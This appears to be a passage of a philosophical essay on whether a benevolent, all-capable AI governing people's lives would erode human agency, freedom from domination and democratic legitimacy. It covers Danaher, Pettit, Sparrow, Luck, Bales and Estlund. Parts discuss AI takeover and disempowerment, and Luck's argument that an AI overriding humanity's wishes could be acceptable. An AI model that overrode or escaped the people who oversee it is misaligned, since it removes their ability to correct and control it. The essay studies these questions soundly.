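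The second premise needs more support, because losing agency in one activity may not matter. If cars drive themselves, people can put the effort into something else, and Danaher accepts that they might end up with more agency overall. He therefore has to show that machines will take over in every important part of life, and he points to three trends. Machines will replace most workers, and a basic income would support those workers but make them recipients instead of producers. Algorithms will guide more and more official decisions. An official who refuses someone welfare because an algorithm flags possible fraud, and who can't follow or question its reasoning, is hardly exercising moral judgement. And in private life, where people might otherwise use their agency, they increasingly let software find them partners and prompt them to exercise.

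Berman Chan (2020), in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity*, replies that Danaher relies on two undefended assumptions. The first is that the machines will be friendly. Unfriendly machines would probably try to destroy humans, who would be useless to them and compete with them for resources. People would then either fight back, which takes considerable agency, or die, so passivity would not be the problem in either case. The second assumption is that most people will give in to the temptation to rely too much on AI assistants in their private lives. They could instead exercise their agency by resisting that temptation.

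Chan's point about friendliness barely weakens Danaher's argument, because Danaher can restate the argument as a warning about what happens if the machines are friendly, and the flawless system is friendly by definition. The point about temptation identifies a real gap. By Danaher's own account, the first two trends leave private life as a place where agency could flourish, so his conclusion depends on the third. For that trend he offers only dating services, fitness devices and a remark about psychological biases, which is too little to support the second premise. His argument still supports a more modest claim, that people will have less occasion to act as moral agents at work and in government.

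That claim fits officials better than claimants. Danaher's rubber-stamping official no longer makes a moral decision that he used to make, whereas Dana never made the decision about her own benefit. She loses a person who might have listened to her, which may matter a great deal, but she does not lose any moral agency of her own.

The first premise also proves less than it seems to. Danaher shows that Western societies have built a great deal on agency, but someone could accept this history and still ask whether those societies were right, or whether their values suited a world in which people had to look after themselves because nothing else would.

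### The experience machine and the result machine

Chan doubts that people would surrender their private lives to AI, and cites a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick in support. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they desired. They could programme a whole life in advance, plug in and feel as if they were living it. Many readers say they would refuse. Chan reports that they care more about living their own lives and actually having certain traits than about the pleasure.

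This is a weak forecast. The experience machine presents a single dramatic choice, and people can see exactly what they would give up. Dana never faces such a choice, because the system offers to fill in one form, then to answer the landlord, then to handle her son's school, and it makes sense to accept each time. Chan concedes that people who intend to resist might still give in, and argues only that Danaher must show that most of them will.

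The thought experiment works better as an argument about value. If people have reason to refuse the machine, something besides pleasant experience matters to them. But it isn't clear that what matters is making their own decisions. A person in the machine loses contact with the real world and other people, as well as the chance to do anything. Some people may also refuse because they dislike leaving the life they know.

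Suppose that everything is real and someone else solves every problem. Dana's bedroom is dry, her son is safe, and she knows how it all came about. She has lost no contact with reality, even though she solved none of the problems herself. Nozick briefly imagined a similar case, a "result machine" that brings about in the real world whatever its user would have brought about. He found it disturbing because it would live people's lives for them.

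Intuitions about this case are much less uniform and depend on the problem. Few people would mind if somebody else cured their child's illness, but many would mind if somebody else brought the child up, even if the child turned out just as they had hoped. A parent wants the illness gone and does not care who cures it. Bringing up a child, however, is a large part of what many parents want to do with their lives, and they can't get that from the result alone. So deciding and acting seem to have a value of their own in some parts of life and very little in others. For most people, mould is like the illness, while the choice between safety and a sister looks more like bringing up the child.

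Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, holds that no reward can make up for losing autonomy. Krook imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and in effect places the whole species under a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian decides for someone judged unable to decide well. People would have to either submit or assert themselves and get worse results. Krook compares a person who submits in exchange for better results to the "happy slave" described by defenders of American slavery.

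The comparison with slavery does not support so strong a claim. Krook quotes Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, as saying that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. That gives us reason to think the slaveholders were wrong about the slaves' happiness, but we can't use it to judge the life of someone who really is happy and has not been beaten or sold. People also accept smaller losses of autonomy for good reasons, as when a patient under anaesthetic leaves decisions to the surgeon. A total and permanent loss may be different, but Krook would need to explain where the difference begins.

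### Yudkowsky on help that leaves room

In *Free to Optimize* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests two ways that too much help can spoil a life. The help can be so strong that it cuts the connection between a person's choices and what happens to her, or she can believe it is so reliable that she stops trying. Yudkowsky rejects hiding the help as a solution to the second problem, because people want to steer their own lives, not merely believe that they do.

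He explains the first with an example about money. An AI aims to ensure that someone makes at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn $999,750 by herself, so it gives her $250 and leaves. On one view she made 99.975% of the money, but on another she made no difference, because the AI would have given her the whole million if it had predicted that she would do nothing. If she would earn *e* dollars alone, her total is max(*e*, 1,000,000), which is $1,000,000 for every *e* up to that amount.

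Now suppose that the AI gives her a million dollars whatever she does. Her total is 1,000,000 + *e*, and every dollar she earns makes her a dollar richer. The AI has given her 4,000 times as much money but interfered less with her control over the result. By this reckoning, how passive help makes someone depends little on the amount of help and mainly on how the helper would have responded if that person had acted differently. This is why Yudkowsky adds that the million would be as bad as the $250 if the AI had calculated it to bring her to a chosen total of $1,999,750.

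The same sum applies to a familiar choice in welfare policy. A benefit that tops everyone up to a fixed income cancels small increases in earnings, while a flat grant does not. The sum also applies to Dana's dispute. If the system would have had the mould treated whatever she said or did, then her complaint made no difference, even if the system acknowledged it.

Yudkowsky's solution is a world with better rules that are stable and simple enough for people to understand and use, and with no "meddling gods" beyond that. He takes the idea from law, where courts follow precedent partly so that people can predict the consequences of what they do. People don't pray to gravity to spare their aeroplane, because they know it makes no exceptions. The advocates of a ruling superintelligence, by contrast, wanted it because it could safely make an exception whenever a rule gave a bad result. Yudkowsky's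 rules would sometimes give Dana a worse result than a tailored decision, but she could work out what would follow from each of her options before choosing. Simple rules may not always be available, though. Yudkowsky himself remarks that no one person can know all the rules of a modern legal system.

The psychology researcher Miya Perry would have AI add to people's agency more directly. Perry (2023), in *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea*, objects to building an AI that works out what humans value and then acts on it, partly because people's values change with their surroundings and nobody can state them completely. She instead describes a chatbot that questions a young man who comes home miserable after a girl fails to laugh at his jokes. Without giving advice, it asks when else he has felt this way and what those occasions had in common, until he recognises that he habitually thinks he is not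 worth people's time. Perry expects him to see choices he had missed. Such a tool could help Dana find out what she thinks about moving, but it could not treat her ceiling.

### Games, purpose and other people

Yudkowsky doubts that setting themselves new problems would be enough to give people a good life once all their existing problems had been solved. *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) discusses the Culture, Banks's fictional society, whose citizens have elaborate games to play. Yudkowsky objects that games have no lasting consequences and are not part of the story of a person's life. The citizens also do good works among less advanced peoples, but any of the Culture's AI Minds could do these better and faster. He thinks people need others to need them, and that giving them small jobs to make them feel useful doesn't meet this need.

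He compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who defeats the witch while four children merely accompany him. He suspects most people would prefer to have the same wealth and health without greater beings taking over the main role. He would let humans grow more intelligent over time and decide for themselves what to do with the galaxy. He thinks this preference should count but doesn't claim that it settles the matter.

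Yudkowsky's objection that humans would no longer play the main part is less persuasive for individuals than for humanity. Almost nobody today is a main character in history, and most people seem to bear it. Dana will never decide the future of the galaxy, with or without Minds, but her son needs her in particular, and he would still need her if a cleverer being lived in the next street. The objection is much stronger against making people unnecessary than against outclassing them.

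In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) takes the second condition to its extreme. He asks what life would be for in a "solved world", where humans have developed superintelligence safely and used it well, and no practical purpose requires human effort. Hammerton (2024), in a review of the book, explains that Bostrom separates two problems. "Shallow redundancy" means that machines do all the jobs, and Bostrom thinks a culture of leisure could cope with it. "Deep redundancy" means that effort has become pointless even in private life. Nobody needs to exercise, because tiny robots can condition the body during sleep, or to study, because an AI can edit knowledge into the brain.

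Bostrom is still fairly optimistic. He thinks lives like these could contain enormous pleasure and beauty, and that people with enhanced minds could appreciate far more than anyone can now. AI could also design challenges for them, which he calls "artificial purpose". The Independent gives his example of Everest, which people climb although nobody needs to. He also thinks relationships can give people purpose. When someone makes a gift by hand for a person she loves, no machine can take her place, because it matters that she made it. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2024), reviewing *Deep Utopia*, reports that much of the book looks to social life for a source of purpose.

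Bostrom also questions whether a meaningful life requires people to produce anything good. A prominent theory by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz implies that it does, in which case the solved world lacks part of what makes life meaningful. Bostrom asks why it would not be enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates the good things that exist. Hammerton finds the question worthwhile but notes that Bostrom doesn't defend his own theory against its rivals or say how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning. Without this, readers can't tell from the book whether the pleasure gained would outweigh the meaning lost.

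Bayesian Investor complains instead that Bostrom mentions only in passing that some Eastern traditions discourage attachment to purpose, though this may be a better answer than the ones he develops. On this view, the worry about purpose belongs mainly to academics in rich Western societies. The same concern applies to Mill and Danaher, whose arguments draw on the traditions they were brought up in. This is a reason to be careful about claims that every human life needs the same amount of deciding, though it doesn't prove Mill or Danaher wrong.

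These replacements do more than Mill would have expected. Chosen difficulty gives people effort and skill, and relationships give them something to do that nobody else can do for them, but none of the replacements gives people a say in what happens to them. Dana could climb mountains every weekend and still have no part in deciding whether she lives near her sister. Relationships may even make having no say worse, since so many of the decisions that matter to her are about her son and her sister. A system that made those decisions would take over part of the relationships that were supposed to compensate her for not making them.

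### What studies of control and choice have found

Experiments can test only the claim about happiness. The best-known test is a nursing home experiment that the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin published in 1976. Staff told the residents of one floor that they were responsible for their own lives there, offered each of them a plant to look after, and let them choose which night to see a film. Staff promised the residents of another floor good care, gave them plants that the nurses watered, and chose their film night for them. Three weeks later the first group was happier and more active.

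At an 18-month follow-up, fewer of the first group had died. This result became famous, but it is the least secure. Rodin and Langer later published a correction because they had miscalculated the statistic for deaths, and the difference fell short of the usual standard of significance. The experiment also compared two floors, so other differences between the floors might explain some of the effect.

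Studies of people without paid work provide evidence from much larger groups. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Stephanie Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, compares unemployed people, retired people, lottery winners and others to see how people might fare if AI did most jobs. Losing a job against one's will does serious harm. In a Danish study of factory closures, workers who lost their jobs were 79% more likely to die in that year than they would otherwise have been, and 11% more likely 20 years later. Retired people also have no job, but in large American surveys over 90% of them are satisfied with their lives.

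Chan and colleagues think that choice explains much of this contrast. Between 20% and 30% of retired people feel that something such as illness or a layoff forced them to retire. They report worse physical and mental well-being than those who chose to retire, even after researchers account for health, income and type of job. Lottery winners can choose freely whether to work, and between 85% and 89% of those in American and Swedish studies kept working, though many in Sweden took unpaid leave or cut their hours.

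The evidence is consistent across countries, but it doesn't isolate the effect of choice. People who have to retire have usually had some other bad news, and statistical controls may not remove all of its effects. Another result in the review suggests a different cause. When unemployed Germans reached retirement age, their life satisfaction rose noticeably, although their income and daily routine hardly changed and they had no more control than before. Chan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the end of a stigma, since nobody expects a pensioner to have a job.

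The findings about mothers are the most relevant to Dana. In one study, the best predictor of a mother's well-being was whether her situation matched her wishes. Mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job did worst, even compared with those who worked for the money and would have preferred to be at home. This shows that people do better when they have what they want, which the flawless system gives them, though Chan and colleagues count it as evidence for choice. None of these studies includes people who received exactly what they would have chosen without having to choose it, so they can't show whether such people would be worse off.

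These studies also measure well-being, but Tocqueville's objection was not about well-being. He would have been more worried if every resident of the nursing home had been happier on the floor where the nurses watered the plants. Satisfaction surveys therefore cannot answer his objection, or Mill's claim that the active character is best in itself.

Anyone who defends human decisions on the ground that deciding is good for people faces a further difficulty. The flawless system could use the same studies to determine that Dana does better with some decisions left to her, and it would leave her as many as suited her health, much as the staff handed out the plants. She would make real choices with real effects, but the system would have decided which choices she got, and it could take them back if her well-being no longer required them.

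## Domination: whether a benevolent ruler can leave people free

If the flawless system can take back the choices it leaves to Dana, she has them only because it lets her. On the republican theory of freedom, whose best-known modern defender is the philosopher Philip Pettit, this would make her unfree even if the system never took any of them back. The theory goes back to ancient Rome, where the opposite of a free person was a slave. A slave with a kind master might do as he liked all day, but he was still under the master's power. Unlike Mill's objection to the good despot, the republican objection does not depend on passivity harming people, so it would apply even if Dana were busy, capable and content.

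### Power that nobody checks

Pettit's best-known definition, from *Republicanism* (1997), is that someone dominates another person to the extent that they can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) defines interfering with a choice as removing an option, making it more burdensome, misleading the person about it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. It calls a power arbitrary if its holder can use it at will and without any check. Such a power need not be used randomly or unjustly. A judge who decided every case correctly would still have arbitrary power if nobody could review her rulings or remove her.

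The more familiar view, which the philosopher Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, is that people are free as long as nobody obstructs them. By that standard, a horse is free when its rider keeps the reins loose and lets it wander where it likes. Pettit disagrees, because the rider can pull the reins at any moment. Similarly, he says an employee has latitude but not liberty if her boss lets her say what she likes at election time but could fire her for speaking out about politics.

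The views also differ on interference that people control. A tax removes some of their options, but in Pettit's theory it need not dominate them if they share control of the government that imposes it.

This is a stricter standard than Sen's "effective freedom", which Dana would have if the system did what she would choose because she would choose it. Pettit would also ask whether she could do anything if the system stopped following her choices.

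A defender of negative liberty might reply that a kind master is worrying only because he might start to interfere. Pettit answers that this risk is a concern, but being under someone's power is also a concern in itself, however small the risk becomes. The philosophers Niko Kolodny and Thomas Simpson object that this would make domination inescapable, because a large enough group could always overpower anyone. Pettit replies that a group can dominate only if it exists as an agent and knows of its power. Dana's neighbours might band together and force her out, but until they form such a group, she faces only the possibility of domination.

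Pettit cares most about protecting basic liberties, such as managing one's own affairs, moving home and having access to material resources, all of which are at stake for Dana. He doesn't demand protection from every slight. He thinks people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, which he calls the eyeball test. Goodwill can't replace that protection. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife Nora, and on Pettit's view she would need the law to change even if Torvald had only good intentions toward her.

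### Sparrow's case against a friendly master

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's theory to superintelligence. He starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. People who worry about superintelligence have since put much of their effort into making it friendly, meaning that it considers human interests. Sparrow argues that people would still be pets even if this effort succeeded.

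Sparrow argues that a friendly AI could dominate us even if it interfered only for our good, just as a dictator who does this is still a dictator. Power over people is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it.

An AI ruler might let people decide what they wanted and then find the best way to achieve it, much as an executive carries out the will of a legislature. Sparrow sees some merit in this, and accepts that AI can be a useful tool for people's own goals. But he says that power in a free society must be "hostage to reason". The government has to justify what it does, and citizens who are not convinced can stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power. If so, people could tell the AI what they thought, but it would listen only because it chose to.

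Designers might then try to build in benevolence, so that the AI never wanted to harm people and never wanted to change. Sparrow answers that the AI could still harm people if it wanted to, so they would remain subject to its will. To keep them free, its design would have to make it incapable of wanting to act against their interests. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and he isn't sure that something with fixed desires would be an agent, or genuinely intelligent. Fixed desires would also fix the AI's idea of what is good for people, which might come to differ from their own.

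Finally, Sparrow argues that people could not meet such an AI as equals, so they would fail the eyeball test. He expects that they would pander to it the way cats and dogs work to please the people who feed them. They would also find it hard to make plans while worrying about how the AI might react.

He concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, we should reconsider whether to do AI research at all. He allows that in some circumstances we should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets, but says we should see this as a threat, not a promise.

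Anyone who accepts Pettit's theory should probably accept Sparrow's claims about benevolence and consultation, provided that nobody could actually stop the AI. His treatment of built-in benevolence is less convincing. He doubts that an AI with fixed desires would be an agent, but in Pettit's theory only an agent can dominate. If the AI were not an agent, it could not be our master, and the designers would have solved the problem.

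Pettit, however, counts any system as an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representation of them. He includes a team of lifeguards who have a ready plan for each kind of emergency, and says they would dominate beachgoers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. An AI with fixed desires would probably be an agent by this standard.

Whether the AI's power would be arbitrary depends on which of Pettit's definitions one uses. In 1997 he called interference arbitrary if nothing forced it to track the interests of the people affected, as they themselves saw them. An AI that could not want to do anything else would be forced by its design to track those interests. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he asked instead whether the people affected control the interference. Nobody would control this AI, however reliably it served them. The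 later definition supports Sparrow, but it also makes the power seem less troubling, because the rider was a threat in that he could pull the reins whenever he wanted to, and this AI could never want to.

### Luck's parallel with God

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, reconstructs Sparrow's argument in four steps:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If that is right, we should want to avoid domination of any kind.
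3. If we should want to avoid domination, a friendly super-AI is something we should not want.
4. So we should not want a friendly super-AI to exist.

The third step depends on the claim that even a friendly super-AI could interfere arbitrarily in our choices. Luck then replaces the AI with God to produce an argument that we should not want God to exist. Many people would find this hard to accept, including some nonbelievers who would like there to be a God. Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, from which Swinburne infers that God is also perfectly good. The argument requires only a being with at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the AI. It applies even to a God who could intervene in the world but never does.

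Anyone who agrees with Sparrow but wants God to exist has to find a relevant difference between God and a benevolent AI. Luck goes through Sparrow's points and finds none. God's goodness is not a relevant difference, because Sparrow holds that benevolence doesn't remove domination. God might consult people before flooding the world, but they could not overthrow God if they disagreed, nor could they look God in the eye as equals. Philosophers do not usually take God's inability to want evil to show that God is not an agent, so fixed benevolence might not stop an AI from being one either.

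Luck therefore questions the premise that we should want to be free. He imagines two futures in which a friendly AI helps people transform themselves with new technology. Despite the AI's efforts, they become decadent, and then so afraid of losing their luxuries that they plan to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten them. In one future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can do so, and it prevents the attack. Luck thinks the second future is better, even though the AI dominates humanity in it.

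Luck concludes that we should not want to be so free that nothing could dominate us even for the right reasons. The right sort of ruler would make us what Luck calls "optimally free", giving us as much freedom as possible while keeping the power to step in when that was right. Such a ruler would often hold back, since preventing a wrong is not always worth the loss of freedom. For example, Luck would stop a parent who punished a child by burning them with a cigarette, but not one who scolded a child slightly too harshly.

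Luck also uses parenting as his everyday example of acceptable domination. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should have some unchecked power over their children, because removing it would deprive the children of good care and intimacy, but that parents should dominate them as little as possible. Luck agrees that adults differ from children in important ways, and he uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible.

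The story of the two futures is a good answer to the view that freedom must always come first. If humanity had controlled the AI enough to be free in Pettit's sense, it could also have gone ahead with the attack. But the attack would harm others, and people who value freedom already accept limits on what they may do to others. The story gives them no reason to accept a master for their own good. In Dana's case, it supports a power to keep her former partner away from the flat, but offers little support for a power to move Dana to another town, which would be paternalistic.

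Someone who accepts Luck's parallel could still reject both rulers, like an atheist who is glad that nobody is in charge of the universe. Or they could welcome both and accept the loss of freedom as worthwhile. Luck is close to the second position. He hopes he would not begrudge the right kind of AI its existence, but he is not confident that a friendly super-AI would be that kind. Since Sparrow also admits exceptions, the two may disagree mainly about how bad the loss of freedom is.

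A reader could also accept everything Luck says about what God and the AI could do to us, and still treat the cases differently because of how the AI would come to exist. People would choose to build the AI, and would have to do so before they could be certain it was good, whereas nobody chooses whether God exists, and a perfectly good God is good by definition. The AI might also have an owner who could give it new instructions, and God has no owner.

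### What people would lose

"Losing power" can mean several things. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, distinguishes power over people, the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not, from power to do things. Power over people isn't always bad for them. A basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but with the players' consent and for their benefit. Bales uses "domination" only for illegitimate power over someone. He calls the loss of the power to build a good life "incapacitation", and humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation "disenfranchisement".

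People can suffer one of these losses without the others. Domination always comes at someone else's expense, but gaining the power to do things need not. In Bales's example, a researcher who cures cancer gets rich and also improves other people's health, so they can do more too. He also imagines humans keeping most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People could flourish on Earth without having any say in most of what happened in the galaxy.

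Bales writes about AI systems that seize power and have no concern for human flourishing, so his predictions don't apply to the flawless system. He also considers the arguments for radical disempowerment speculative, partly because they assume that AI systems will have goals on a vast scale. But his distinctions help to show what Dana would lose. She would not be incapacitated, since a dry flat, a steady income and safety from her former partner let her do more than she could before. Whether humanity had been disenfranchised would depend on who set the system's aims, which we can't tell from her case alone. But she would still be dominated, because the system would hold power over her even if it never misused that power.

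Comparisons with slaves and pets may make this loss look worse than it is. Slaves usually lost their earnings, their families and their physical safety too. Pettit himself quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl's remark that "lots of things are wrong" with slavery and caste. Our horror at slavery is therefore weak evidence about a case where the ruler's unused power is the only possible wrong. That power may still be wrong, but Sparrow needs to show how much it matters on its own.

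Domination also comes in degrees, and Dana already lives under some. Her caseworker can hold up the rent money, her landlord knows that she can't easily afford to move, and her former partner frightens her into changing her plans. Pettit thinks that protecting people from one another's power is a primary task of the state, so by his standard the flawless system would add to her freedom by restraining these three. She would exchange several people who might well abuse their power for one system that almost certainly would not. But she could appeal against the caseworker and sue the landlord, while she might have no way of resisting the system. Without knowing who could stop the system, we can't easily say whether she would be freer overall.

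Bales notes that a group of AI systems could develop institutions that limited what any member could do to humans. This would be safer than relying on a single system's will, but Dana would still have no check of her own on their power, because she would depend on the group continuing to police itself.

### The system's power and its owners' power

Nobody controls Sparrow's AI, but people do control the systems that governments and companies use now. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) discuss who should choose the norms that an AI follows. One worry they examine is that some people could use those norms to coerce others illegitimately, with the AI as their tool rather than the ruler. They suggest combining expert judgement and public input with safeguards against AI monopolies.

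In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) argues that the companies behind social media and advertising algorithms already dominate their users, who have few ways of holding them to account. Hamilton's example is a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that advertisements on other devices don't spoil the surprise. No advertisement has yet interfered with his plans, but he has changed his behaviour to avoid one. The case is mild, and he can still protect himself, but Dana would have no such simple protection when dealing with a benefit system.

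*Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) argues that automation can also reduce domination. An official with discretion has power over the people she deals with, like a police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion". An automated rule has no will or moods, so nobody has to flatter it. Sparks and Jayaram accept that a bank's lending algorithm may just carry out the bankers' will. They think a public system could avoid this if the people's representatives, or officials acting for them, introduced it, if it gave weight only to factors that everyone could accept, and if citizens could contest its decisions. Dana's benefit would then depend less on any one person's will than it does with a caseworker.

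This argument works better for a system that applies known rules than for one that pursues goals. The flawless system works out what is best in each case, so it has at least as much discretion as the caseworker it replaces. It is also an agent by Pettit's definition, so it could itself dominate Dana.

Kolodny defends a rival theory. He objects to subordination, which is people ranking below other people. As Pettit explains, Kolodny thinks that only natural persons can be someone's superior, so a state cannot subordinate its citizens but the officials who act for it can. The same reasoning would presumably apply to an AI system, so Dana could complain of being subordinated by the people who direct the system, but not by the system itself.

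Under the faulty system, the ministry holds nearly all the power. It set the savings target, and it can rewrite the software or switch it off. Making the system kinder would do little for Dana as long as the ministry could overrule it. She needs the protections people need against any ministry, such as courts, elections and a right of appeal.

The flawless system makes its owners' power easier to overlook. Suppose a company owns and runs it and could change its instructions overnight. Even though the system treats Dana perfectly, the company dominates her, because it could end her income, housing and police protection at any time. If she had a dispute with the company over her rent, she would have to worry about her safety too.

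Now suppose the system would refuse any instruction to harm Dana. The company would lose its power over her, but the system would gain a power that no human can check, which is the situation Sparrow describes. Giving Dana sole command would not solve the problem either, because an obedient system increases the power of whoever commands it, and she would then dominate her landlord. Pettit's theory requires the people subject to the system to control it together, on equal terms.

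Shared control may not work if the system is much more capable than the people who share it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that republicans usually respond to domination by reforming institutions, for example by replacing officials or limiting their mandates. If the domination comes from a gap in ability, there is no faulty institution to reform. Legislators know less about money than an independent central bank does, but they understand enough to judge its work and change its mandate. Rost argues that a formal right to override a superintelligence would be of little use to people who could not exercise it in practice, and that applying Pettit's theory to such a case will probably require new theoretical work.

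That gap is wider for some of the decisions about Dana than for others. A court could check her benefit against her payslips and the published rules, even if a superintelligence had calculated it. A prediction that her former partner will attack her if she stays in town would be much harder to check. The judges might have full legal power to cancel the move but no way to tell whether cancelling it would get her killed.

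## Participation: whether rule by algorithm can be legitimate

A court that cannot check the system's prediction about Dana's former partner has an obvious reason to accept it, which is that the system predicts better than the court can. Philosophers have long asked why superior knowledge should not also decide who governs. Plato wanted philosophers to rule, and modern writers call rule by those who know best epistocracy. If epistocracy would be illegitimate even when the rulers decided well, legitimacy, the moral standing to make and enforce decisions, must depend on more than the quality of the decisions.

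### Why those who know better should not simply rule

The philosopher David Estlund takes the case for epistocracy more seriously than most defenders of democracy do. Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, restates the argument that worries him:

1. There are outcomes by which we ought to judge whether a way of making public decisions is legitimate, and they don't depend on the procedure itself.
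2. In any society, some people are better than others at knowing what those outcomes are.
3. If so, a procedure is more likely to be legitimate if those people have all or most of the authority.
4. So a procedure is more likely to be legitimate if authority lies with an elite who know better.

Estlund accepts that some people would govern better than others, but denies that this gives them authority. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he asks the would-be expert ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In his view, nobody may impose rules on others without a justification that all qualified views could accept. A qualified view is roughly a reasonable one, so fanatics do not get a veto. Reasonable people may agree that some are wiser than the rest, but they will not agree on which ones. A devout voter and a secular economist would pick different experts. Giving everyone a vote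 doesn't require either of them to accept the other's experts, and Estlund thinks it is legitimate as long as it also produces better decisions than choosing at random would.

Estlund (2019) points out in *Epistocratic Paternalism* that democracy makes people equally subject to one another's power rather than freeing them from it, because nobody has legal power over another person who lacks the same power in return. He doesn't think this answers the case for rule by experts, since a right to this equality might have exceptions, as the right against paternalism does. Adults may overrule a young child who is about to make a serious mistake. Estlund argues that defenders of democracy must therefore explain why experts shouldn't overrule voters, whose mistakes also harm other people, but he doesn't claim that they can't.

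He does suggest that being better at deciding is probably not enough to justify overruling someone, who must also fall below some threshold of competence. The flawless system might govern far better than the voters in Dana's country, but that would not show that the voters govern badly enough to lose their say.

Some other objections to epistocracy apply only to human experts. Kogelmann (2022), in *Finding the Epistocrats*, argues that there is no way to identify the politically competent. *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed* examines the objection that advantaged groups would have more power. People could test an AI on past cases, and an AI belongs to no advantaged group. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular objections do not apply to an AI that is more likely to be right than any person or group.

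Estlund's own answer is harder to rebut. An AI could show that it forecasts inflation better than any economist, but this would give a devout voter no reason to accept its view of abortion.

### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Danaher models a second argument on Estlund's. By algocracy he doesn't mean that machines seize power. He means government in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so structure and limit what people can do. A tax office whose software picks out people to audit is partly algocratic even if staff send the letters. The argument is short:

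1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algocratic systems limits how far they can do either.
3. So this reliance threatens legitimacy.

The first premise assumes that both results and procedures matter. Danaher thinks that if only results mattered, a court could justify treating a witness cruelly to get more accurate evidence. If only procedures mattered, a process that treated everyone with respect could be legitimate even if it clearly led to bad decisions.

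Public debate has mostly been about secrecy, as when companies and governments gather people's data without their consent. Danaher is more concerned about opacity, because openness may not fix it. Even if a ministry published all its code and used only data that people had willingly given, nobody might be able to follow how it reached a decision.

Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is shelf space. This wastes less space than sorting the goods by type, and the workers know what the system is for, but they couldn't find anything without it. Danaher fears that public administration could get into the same position through a series of sensible improvements. If a tax system picks out likely evaders, for example, he thinks citizens need to know more than that it does so. They must be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, though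 they don't need every detail.

The writer Evgeny Morozov has urged people to resist such systems, even by sabotage. Danaher doubts that people could resist them, because the technology that feeds the systems is everywhere and people stop noticing it. He also doubts that they should, since an understaffed tax office may catch far more evasion with software, and a carefully built system might treat minorities more fairly than officials with unconscious biases do.

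He then considers ways to keep the systems and restore participation:

- **Human review.** European law already gave people a right not to be subject to some purely automated decisions. But reviewers can't assess reasoning they don't understand, and if only experts understand it, the experts become the new elite.
- **Enhancing people's minds.** Drugs or implants might narrow the gap between citizens and experts, but modest improvements would not let anyone follow a system that handles billions of data points.
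- **Watching the officials.** Citizens could record their dealings with the authorities, but a recording does not explain an algorithm.
- **A personal AI assistant.** People would depend on whoever made the assistant, and might just defer to it. Danaher notes that in the human-computer chess teams of the time, top players could be a handicap because they second-guessed the computer too often.

Danaher thinks that review and enhancement might work together, but he is pessimistic about achieving both in time.

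Assistants look more useful now than in 2016. Dana can give a chatbot a long decision letter and ask which facts counted against her and which rule to cite in reply. Since Danaher doesn't require a very detailed understanding, this might be enough, provided that the letter states the real reasons for the decision. The flawless system might explain its decisions so clearly that she would need no assistant. That would solve the problem of opacity but not the problem of participation, because she could understand every decision and still have no influence on any of them.

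### Who owes the explanation?

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations owed to the public. A minister who cannot say why Dana lost her benefit has failed in a duty to her. But algorithms do not seem to have such duties, so Volkov concludes that the standards we use for human rulers apply to them with less force. Critics of algocracy would then need another basis for calling it illegitimate.

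Dana can't demand reasons from a flood that destroys her flat either, but she could demand them from the ministry if it had diverted a river down her street. Volkov's argument moves the problem to those who install the system or rely on it.

Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers have duties of consideration towards the people they decide about, and that using an automated system sometimes violates these duties. On this view, an official who cuts Dana's benefit because of a score he can't interpret may wrong her even though the software does not. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* also requires an organisation that wants to use an algorithm to justify it by standards that the people affected could reasonably endorse, which is close to Estlund's test. Courts can enforce such duties. *The contractual vacuum* describes how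 the District Court of The Hague held that a Dutch framework for detecting welfare fraud violated the right to private life because it was not transparent or foreseeable enough.

However, installers may be unable to meet their obligations. *The contractual vacuum* warns that when a public body buys AI from an outside supplier, it remains formally responsible for its decisions, but the evidence behind them is held elsewhere. Dana could then have a right to reasons that the ministry doesn't have.

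This reply is hardest to defend when a system has run for so long that the people who installed it are dead and nobody can switch it off. There may then be no living person in breach of a duty. But it would be strange if a government became legitimate because everyone responsible for it had died. The people who installed it seem to have wronged their descendants by leaving them under a power that nobody can hold to account.

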